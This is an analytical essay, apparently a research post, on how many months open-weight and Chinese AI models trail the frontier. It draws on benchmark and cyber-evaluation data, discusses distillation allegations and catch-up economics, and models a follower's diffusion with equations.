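The lag was longer in Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, which uses 60 photographs from three IKEA builds to check whether a model can reason about what it sees. Epoch AI reports that scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. At that average pace, scores rise about 36 percentage points in seven months, a difference that anyone choosing a model for this kind of work would notice.

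Cybersecurity has the most detailed measurements, because governments want to know how long defenders have before attackers can download a capability that only closed models now offer. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, published its first public estimate in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute's staff had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

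AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a technically trained novice could do to those that take an expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months.

The lag was longer when a model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI tests this on simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break through. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to follow a long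 plan.

AISI's method compares an open-weight model with the older closed model it matches, so the method can miss a recent jump at the frontier. Such a jump happened in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce those gains.

The next evaluations suggest that they had not done so by the autumn. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though it thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports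 that Kimi K3 also performs significantly below the most recent frontier models. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the difference in ability is probably larger than the step counts suggest.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counted back from October, that period precedes the public release of GPT-5.5.

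There is also evidence that leads are narrowing. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test from the security company Irregular. Closed models solved their first tasks early in 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that the remaining gap lies more in keeping a long operation going and recovering from setbacks than in knowledge of security. Small differences in reliability add up over many steps, which would explain why AISI also found a longer lag on whole attacks than on short tasks.

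An attacker may also care about price. For tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later with about the same score. A capability may therefore reach far more users once open-weight models have it, even if they get it late.

### The United States and China

Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first reached the level of GPT-4. Epoch calculates the lag for each day by finding how long ago the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as equal. The gap between the countries resembles the gap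 between open-weight and closed models, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

The newest models in that analysis are from December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025. The table updates the comparison with Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. The shorter lag counts from the first American record above the Chinese model's score, and the longer one from the last American record below it.

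| Best Chinese model at release | Released | ECI | Months behind the American frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 19 September 2024 | 129.1 | 3.0 to 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 to 7.6 |
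| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The Chinese lag grew during 2025 and then shrank in the first half of 2026, though not to its early 2025 level. The range for DeepSeek-R1 is wide because o1 had raised the American record in a single six-point jump, and R1's score fell in the middle of that gap. All these figures measure the lag on release day, when it is shortest, which is one reason most of them are below Epoch's average. A two-point error in a model's score changes its lag by nearly two months, so the difference between any two neighbouring rows may be noise. The fall from nearly eight months to about five is more likely to be real, because it is spread over several models from different companies.

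CAISI reached a similar judgement at the low point for China. Its November 2025 evaluation found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American ones. CAISI also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the country's own frontier. The seven models in the table come from three of these companies.

From August 2026 on, reports seemed to contradict one another about how far Chinese models lagged. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) described GLM-5.3 in August. In October, Epoch AI put the same model six to seven months behind in hacking. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on the scale Raschka uses.

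Much of the conflict comes from which tests were used and who ran them. Axios relied on Z.ai's own results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but CyberGym tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. On ExploitBench, which requires turning a vulnerability into a working attack, GLM-5.3 ranked behind both American models. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks, so one strong result counts for less. Raschka's figure is for general capability, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is a different model.

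The reports also compared models in different ways. "Nearly as good" describes the gap between scores on one day, while Epoch's figure is a length of time. A model can rank third and still be half a year behind if the two ahead of it have recently improved a great deal.

Refusals may also have distorted some results. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused certain prompts when evaluators used it through the API. Evaluators could count the task as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, try it. Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable 5 before its launch, recorded such a switch on about 8% of its tasks. A Chinese model can therefore beat Fable 5 on a test that triggers many refusals without being more capable.

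Release dates can understate an American lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies tend to hold their models for months before release, which "massively flatters the Chinese labs", because these keep raising their benchmark scores in the meantime. If an American company tests a finished model for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one two months after that release, the lag is two months by release date but five by completion date. The release lag matters to customers, who can't use a model before its release, but a government that wants to know when each company could build a given model should use the completion lag.

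I think the longer estimates better reflect China's ability to build frontier models, while the shorter ones better reflect what a buyer can get.

### Models the public cannot use

Much of a lead can be invisible in public releases, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic's employees had the model from 24 February 2026, and chosen partners had it from 7 April. The best public model on the ECI on 24 February was GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156.2. Mythos Preview's estimated score was 161, the same as Fable 5's before Epoch revised its scale. If Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were about equally capable, Anthropic's staff had this level of capability 105 days before the public got it with Fable 5's release on 9 June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came within a point of Mythos Preview's estimated score on 23 April, 58 days after staff access began.

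If Mythos Preview were counted from its first internal use, Anthropic's current hold on the record would begin in February, and OpenAI would have held the record for 77% of the days up to 9 June instead of 86%. This recount is unfair to OpenAI, because it dates Anthropic's model by internal use and OpenAI's models by release. OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 Pro for some time before April. The public dates can't establish which company was ahead that spring.

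In a programme called Project Glasswing, the partners used Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before its planned public release. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Other capable models came out in the same months, so Mythos Preview may not account for the whole increase. Still, a group chosen by one company could use a capability that its competitors and most software makers could not buy.

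Even after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 from the public, so outsiders could not evaluate it independently. Chinese companies sometimes hold models back too. Axios reported that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the scores in his figures earlier, using private models.

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. No public leaderboard could have shown this capability. Each company had made its findings separately, which suggests that the two were fairly close in this field, even while both were ahead of anything the public could use. Outsiders cannot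 tell how close without knowing when each model made its discovery.

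## How followers catch up

A follower rarely has to repeat everything the leader did. By the time it starts, chips are cheaper, training methods are better, and the leader has shown what is possible and may be selling access to its own model. The law professor Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI leads can't last because software spreads so easily, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures measure how fast the gap shrank but don't explain why, which matters because a leader can stop some of the things that help followers, such as the sale of access to its model, but not others, such as falling chip prices.

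### Cheaper computing and better algorithms

Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper every year, even if nobody leaks or copies anything. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of the saving came from hardware, since the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every two years. The rest came from algorithms that reached the same accuracy with fewer operations.

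Pilz and colleagues write the relationship as

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

where *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance *p*. Both functions improve over time, with two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the largest spenders can reach capabilities that nobody had before.

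Suppose three developers have large, medium and small budgets, and models gain some useful capability once they pass a certain level of performance. The largest spender reaches that level first. The medium one follows after another round of efficiency gains, and the smallest eventually does too, but by then the largest spender's models are far beyond that level. Old capabilities can therefore spread while the same company keeps its lead in new ones.

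Fogelson and colleagues use a yearly hardware gain of 1.36 times. For algorithms, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues is a sixfold gain each year. On their scale, capability rose by 0.297 a year when training compute stayed the same, and by 0.168 each time compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.72). A year of better algorithms therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by *e* to the power of 0.297/0.168, or about six.

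Together, the two gains cut the cost of a fixed capability about eightfold a year (6 × 1.36 = 8.16). Through the access effect, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $12 million in a year and $1.5 million in two. Through the performance effect, a company that spends $100 million a year from now could train a model that would cost $816 million today.

The algorithmic estimate is the uncertain part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues get about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40, when they look at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with AI risk, gives 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. It contrasts this with the standard older estimate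 of threefold, which covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out the later stages of training. The table applies each figure to the $100 million model, with the same hardware gain throughout.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $25 million | $6.0 million |
| 6-fold | $12 million | $1.5 million |
| 9-fold | $8.2 million | $670,000 |
| 16-fold | $4.6 million | $210,000 |
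| 60-fold | $1.2 million | $15,000 |

The last row is hard to take literally. MIRI's method follows the models that used less training compute than any before them to reach a given capability, so the result depends on how inefficiently the first model at that level used compute. A comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 drive the result, because both companies are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weak algorithms. This is a good reason not to treat 60-fold as a general rate of progress, but a follower may still save that much compute if the first model was very inefficient.

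Even the sixfold figure may overstate the gains for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the measured gains may come from growth in compute rather than a steady flow of new ideas. Some methods save little compute unless the training run is large. A company that trains bigger models each year would then appear to have steadily improving algorithms, but a follower with a small budget would not get the full saving.

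If the cost of matching a model falls eightfold each year, a developer with half the money the leader spent can afford to match it after four months, and one with a tenth of the money can do so after thirteen. Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged the leader by about five months, which falling costs alone would explain if Moonshot had roughly two-fifths of the leader's budget. If Moonshot spent much less than that, it was unusually efficient or had some other help in catching up.

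This calculation assumes that the leader's methods reach everyone immediately. Pilz and colleagues point out that large companies often find improvements first and keep them private. They also note that some design their own chips, which their teams probably use earlier and more cheaply than customers do. The leaders' budgets also grow. Computing for GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. A follower whose budget grows more slowly has to wait longer to reach each new level of capability, even as earlier levels become cheap.

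### Published methods, proof of success and staff

Followers can learn a method in full from a paper on the day it is published. The main obstacle is that leading companies now publish much less. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, it described the model's design, data and training algorithms. Pilz and colleagues note that its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this. Followers that still publish their methods may even help the leader, which can read their papers without sharing its own methods.

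Even if a leader publishes nothing, its product can show followers that a capability is possible. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising, only one works, and each takes two months to test. Testing them one at a time would take eleven months on average to find the one that works. If a follower can tell from the leader's product which approach succeeded, it needs only two months. A follower that learns only that some approach works saves less time, but that knowledge can still persuade it to fund the search.

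When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, for example, it said in general terms that it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach the model to reason. It also said that results improved with more of this training and with more time to reason. It did not publish the training recipe, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November, about ten weeks later, and published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview's release.

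DeepSeek also published its method, which was fairly simple, giving every developer access to a technique that one company had kept secret. DeepSeek gave a model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for getting them right. With enough of this training, the model began to write longer chains of reasoning and correct its own mistakes.

R1 shows how quickly a follower can add one new method to a model it already has. DeepSeek had finished the underlying model, V3, in December 2024, so it didn't have to build everything in those 130 days. GPT-4's rivals had no such head start and took almost a year to match it. R1 also doesn't prove that knowing the goal was enough, because DeepSeek may have used data from OpenAI's models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly linked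 to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. In comments published with the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its web data would have contained some AI-written text.

Employees who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge to their new employers. Pilz and colleagues judged in 2023 that efficiency improvements were spreading mainly in this way because companies had stopped publishing. Large training runs are difficult engineering projects, and someone who has worked on one knows which settings failed and which problems appear only at full scale. A new employer can start using this knowledge within weeks.

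Trade-secret law forbids employees to take files or disclose confidential methods, but those who leave still remember which ideas failed. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A company can limit the loss by paying staff enough to stay or by telling each team only what it needs to know, although restricting information slows its own research. Employees changing companies probably helps American developers keep up with one another more than it helps Chinese ones, since changing employer is much easier within one city than between rival countries.

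### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. A follower can do the same with a competitor's model by sending it many questions and training on the answers. It can also ask the competitor's model to grade the weaker model's work or write practice problems. The weaker model improves in the areas the follower asked about, but the follower does not obtain the competitor's weights or training data.

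The most detailed public allegations are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Allegedly, MiniMax and Moonshot focused on coding and using software tools, while DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers against a marking scheme. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, including some that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

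In July 2026, within days of Kimi K3's announcement, the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to know whether Moonshot had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

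By September OpenAI had made its own accusation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract the private reasoning that its models produce before they answer. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people working for Moonshot but gave no evidence, and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons.

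The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation in a joint advisory that September. ChannelNews' *US Agencies Accuse Chinese AI Firms Of Large-Scale Model Distillation* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai among the companies named. The agencies allege that these companies made millions of requests to American models from 2024 on and obtained billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

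When TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three companies that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly. The Chinese government has replied on their behalf. On 27 July, a Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry offered no evidence for its claim about American companies. It rejected the American accusations again on 9 September, describing distillation as a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

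Some outside researchers also saw no evidence for the case against Kimi K3, and some of them pointed to the model's technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). OpenAI's statement came two months after their criticism but does little to answer it, because it gives no evidence for its attribution.

Anthropic's records are substantial evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, although outsiders can't inspect them. Whether distillation explains the companies' progress is a separate question. Anthropic writes that their advances depend "in significant part" on what they took from American models, but it publishes no measurement. It also has an interest in the answer, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and cites distillation to argue that Chinese progress doesn't show those restrictions are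 failing.

Moonshot had at most 37 days to use Fable 5's answers before it announced Kimi K3. That is too little time for them to have shaped the whole model, though it may have been enough to improve the final stage of training. The ministry makes a similar argument, citing the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. But if MiniMax did switch to a new Claude model within a day, a short interval does not rule out distillation. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleges it did.

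The activity OpenAI describes came later still. It began on about 1 July and peaked after Kimi K3's announcement, so it can explain very little of that model's performance. It could have contributed to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appeared in November.

Distilled answers also could not have replaced the first stage of training a large model, which uses trillions of tokens, about a thousand times the billions mentioned in the American advisory. They are much more valuable later, when developers teach a model to use tools, write software or reason through a problem, because a few good examples can then make a large difference.

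Anthropic's counts don't show that more distillation produces a better model. MiniMax had nearly four times as many alleged exchanges as Moonshot, yet it built none of the seven leading Chinese models in the table of Chinese lags. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges and built two of them. This is weak evidence, since the companies differ in budget and skill, and Anthropic can't see any queries they may have made to other companies' models.

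scaling01 tried to find the effect in the timing of progress. From about August to October 2025, Chinese companies improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, which would fit a large increase in distillation. scaling01 doesn't regard this as a good estimate and lists other explanations. Catching up may simply be easier than inventing, since the leader shows which direction to take. The index also tests skills that companies can readily practise for, and the comparison picks out the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, whose gambles may have happened to succeed. scaling01 concludes that distillation contributed something, but that its extent is unknown.

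A better test would be whether the lag grows when leaders cut off access. In the one case observed so far, it did not appear to grow. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three months after OpenAI stopped the July campaign, and on the scale Raschka uses, it was closer to the frontier at its release than Kimi K3 had been. Moonshot may have had other sources by then.

Leaders can reduce distillation by closing suspicious accounts, checking customers' identities, hiding their models' reasoning and sharing warnings with one another. Anthropic is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. These measures probably can't end distillation while companies sell access to millions of people, because the answers customers pay for can also be used as training data. To prevent it completely, a company would have to stop offering the model to outsiders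 and give up the revenue.

### Open weights and theft

When a developer releases a model's weights, others immediately get everything the model can do, but the hardware to run it can be expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to scaling01. At one byte per weight, they would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most individuals would have to rent access from a cloud company, but other AI developers could run the model themselves.

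A developer that downloads an open-weight model can continue training it instead of starting from nothing. It can also distil the model without the original developer noticing, because the questions and answers stay on its own machines. Open weights help the developers furthest behind most, as they can move straight to the level of the best open-weight model. They don't bring anyone to the frontier unless the frontier model is itself open. This way of catching up depends on a few companies, mainly Chinese ones, continuing to publish models that are very expensive to train.

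Theft is the only way a follower could get the leader's best model without the leader's consent, even one it has not released. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, governments and large terrorist groups among those who might attempt it. The main obstacle is the developer's security, which becomes harder to maintain as more employees and partners have access. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared on a public website about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model. Spies in the atomic race passed on designs, but someone who steals a model, like someone who downloads an open-weight one, would lack the means to build its successor.

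### Why copying brings a follower close but not ahead

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of whether rival countries could agree to pause AI development, combines these channels in one equation. The follower's capability *F*<sub>B</sub> grows at the rate

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a_B\,e^{\gamma_B t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} \;+\; \delta\,\max(F - F_B,\,0)$$

where *F* is the leader's capability. The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed *a*<sub>B</sub>, grows at the rate γ<sub>B</sub> as the follower gets more compute, and speeds up as better models help with research, which is what the function φ measures. The second term is diffusion. Each month the follower gains a fixed share δ of the remaining gap between itself and the leader.

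The equation is easiest to follow if own research proceeds at a constant speed *a* and the leader stops. The gap *G* then shrinks by *a* + δ*G* a month. Starting from a gap of *G*₀, the follower draws level after

$$T^{*} = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. The next table shows a follower that is 100 points and six months behind, and needs twelve months to catch up. Under this simple version of the model, those figures imply own research of 3.4 points a month and a δ of about 13%.

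| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

If the leader stops, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up. It closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months, then slows because it has less and less left to copy. By the end, it depends almost entirely on its own research.

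With no research of its own, this follower would gain 13% of the remaining gap each month through diffusion, so it would never fully catch up. If its own research helped it catch up, the diffusion term would then be zero, and it could pass the leader only by doing faster research.

In this model, a leader stays ahead indefinitely if it keeps improving faster than the follower does through its own research. At a constant speed ν, the gap settles at (ν − *a*)/δ. If the leader in the example continues at 16.7 points a month, the gap stays at 100 points and the lag at six months. If it doubles its speed, the gap eventually grows to about 225 points, but the lag rises only to 6.8 months.

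Gan's full calibration models a future period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and it allows research to accelerate. The follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. Gan then varies how much the follower relies on copying while keeping it six months behind.

| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Months to catch a leader that stops |
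|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 |

The follower in the last row has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so this follower has more compute than the leader had when it made its last six months of progress, and can cover the same ground in less time. Two followers with the same measured lag can therefore pose very different threats. One that mainly copies is far from taking the lead, while one that started later but does research as good as the leader's could take it soon after the leader slows down.

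The same arithmetic limits how much time a leader gains from secrecy. In Gan's calibration, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months.

None of these parameters was measured. Gan took both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose δ and the follower's research speed to fit them. The twelve months is thus an input, and diffusion's 81% share follows from it. In the simpler version with constant speeds, changing the assumed lag to four months raises diffusion's share to 94%, and changing it to eight lowers it to 58%. Gan's 81% therefore doesn't measure how much of China's actual progress comes from copying.

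The record since 2023 broadly fits the equation. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index without ever leading it, as the equation predicts for a follower that depends heavily on diffusion. But a shortage of chips could produce the same pattern without any copying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another. Diffusion alone could not have put them ahead, so their own research must be of similar strength.

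A fixed monthly share is also a rough approximation for some channels. Falling costs and staff moves may be gradual, but R1's method became available to every developer on the day it was published. Stealing a model's weights could close the whole gap overnight, though it would not take the thief beyond the stolen model.

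## How a leader could pull away

In the simple version of Gan's model, doubling the leader's speed adds less than a month to a six-month lag, because the follower copies more when there is more to copy. To pull away, a leader needs an advantage that keeps growing because of its lead. Revenue might provide one by paying for more chips. Customers might provide another, because their work shows a developer where its model fails. The most powerful would be AI systems that do AI research, since each better model would speed up work on the next.

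### Compute and revenue

A developer with more compute than its rivals can build a better model using the same methods. Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, training with twice a rival's compute gives the same advantage as a little under five months of algorithmic progress.

However fast both budgets grow, a leader's lead lengthens only if the ratio of its compute to the follower's rises. If both triple their training compute every year and the leader always has twice as much, its lead stays just under five months. If the leader triples its compute each year while the follower doubles its own, the lead grows by nearly three months a year.

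Revenue could raise the ratio, because a better model attracts customers whose payments buy compute for the next one. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel and estimates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year at the time of writing in 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies start with equal revenue, grow 10-fold and 3.5-fold over a year, and spend the same share of revenue on training, the faster one ends the year with 2.9 times as much compute, a lead of about seven months.

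So far, though, the flywheel has helped a challenger. Anthropic had less revenue than OpenAI when this growth began, so its faster growth narrowed the gap. Followers can also fund compute from other sources. Google and Meta can use advertising revenue, and start-ups can raise money from investors before they have many customers. Todd adds that competition from open-source models probably holds prices below what AI is worth to customers, which leaves the leader less to reinvest.

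The companies behind those cheaper models also have to pay for training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the contest between open and closed models as largely a matter of "economic staying power". It predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run short of funds first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the shortage will affect their models three to nine months later. If so, Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November 2026 is weak evidence that its developer can keep up in 2027.

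A leader might also try to buy up the compute that others use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Followers could rent a lot of compute elsewhere, but the leading companies' share is growing. If one company went from an eighth of the world's supply to half and used all the extra compute for training, the gain would be worth about nine months of algorithmic progress. The company could not repeat that gain, because quadrupling its share again would take twice the world's supply.

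### Data from users

Customers can give a developer training data as well as money. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and some sign of whether the model has succeeded. Someone who uses a coding agent at work sets it a real task, then accepts the result, corrects it or gives up. If the developer can use records of these sessions, it gets a large supply of realistic training problems, including many its own staff would not have thought of.

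Interconnects calls this the first clear technical area in which closed models could dominate open ones. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can see where people have trouble. A company that publishes its weights doesn't get this information from the copies people run privately. Distillation doesn't provide it either, because a follower that queries a rival's model gets the model's answers but not the reactions of the rival's customers.

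The advantage from user data has limits. Many business contracts forbid a developer from training on the customer's data, and a model learns less from each additional bug report of the same kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have very large numbers of users, so this data is more likely to put them ahead of smaller developers than ahead of one another. Interconnects finds closed models more robust than open models with similar test scores. User data may be part of the reason, but larger models or better training could have the same effect.

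### Training runs and research budgets

The largest training run does not necessarily produce the best model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

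A model just under Kaplan's figure used at most 2.6 times as much compute as Llama 3.1-405B, which was released two years earlier, in July 2024, and which Meta reported took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, each operation would have 36 times the effect after two years. On those figures, algorithms account for about four-fifths of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

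Other large models have also failed to pull ahead. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it came out in February 2025, scored 137 in an early set of ECI results from Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1, released ten weeks earlier, scored 142, so training o1 to reason at length had achieved more than making GPT-4.5 bigger.

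Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because developers use compute to find better algorithms as well as to train the final model. According to Transformer, developers spend heavily on experiments to test training recipes before committing to a long, costly run. An efficient model can therefore be very expensive to design.

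Some methods may be too expensive for followers to discover. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a method that doubles the effect of compute in a run of 10¹⁵ operations but multiplies it a thousandfold in a run of 10²⁵. A developer that could afford only the smaller run might discard the method. If many important methods are like this, developers with large research budgets can make discoveries that those with small budgets can't, though followers may still be able to copy a method once somebody has found it.

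Kaplan's account is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the developer with the biggest training run wins, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the one with the biggest research budget wins. The record of open-weight models is some evidence against both ideas. Interconnects finds it surprising that the best closed models did not extend their lead over open ones from the second half of 2025 to mid-2026, given how much more compute closed developers had for training and research. Open developers could have kept up by copying closed models, in which case a bigger research budget speeds up the whole field without extending the leader's lead.

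### When AI does the research

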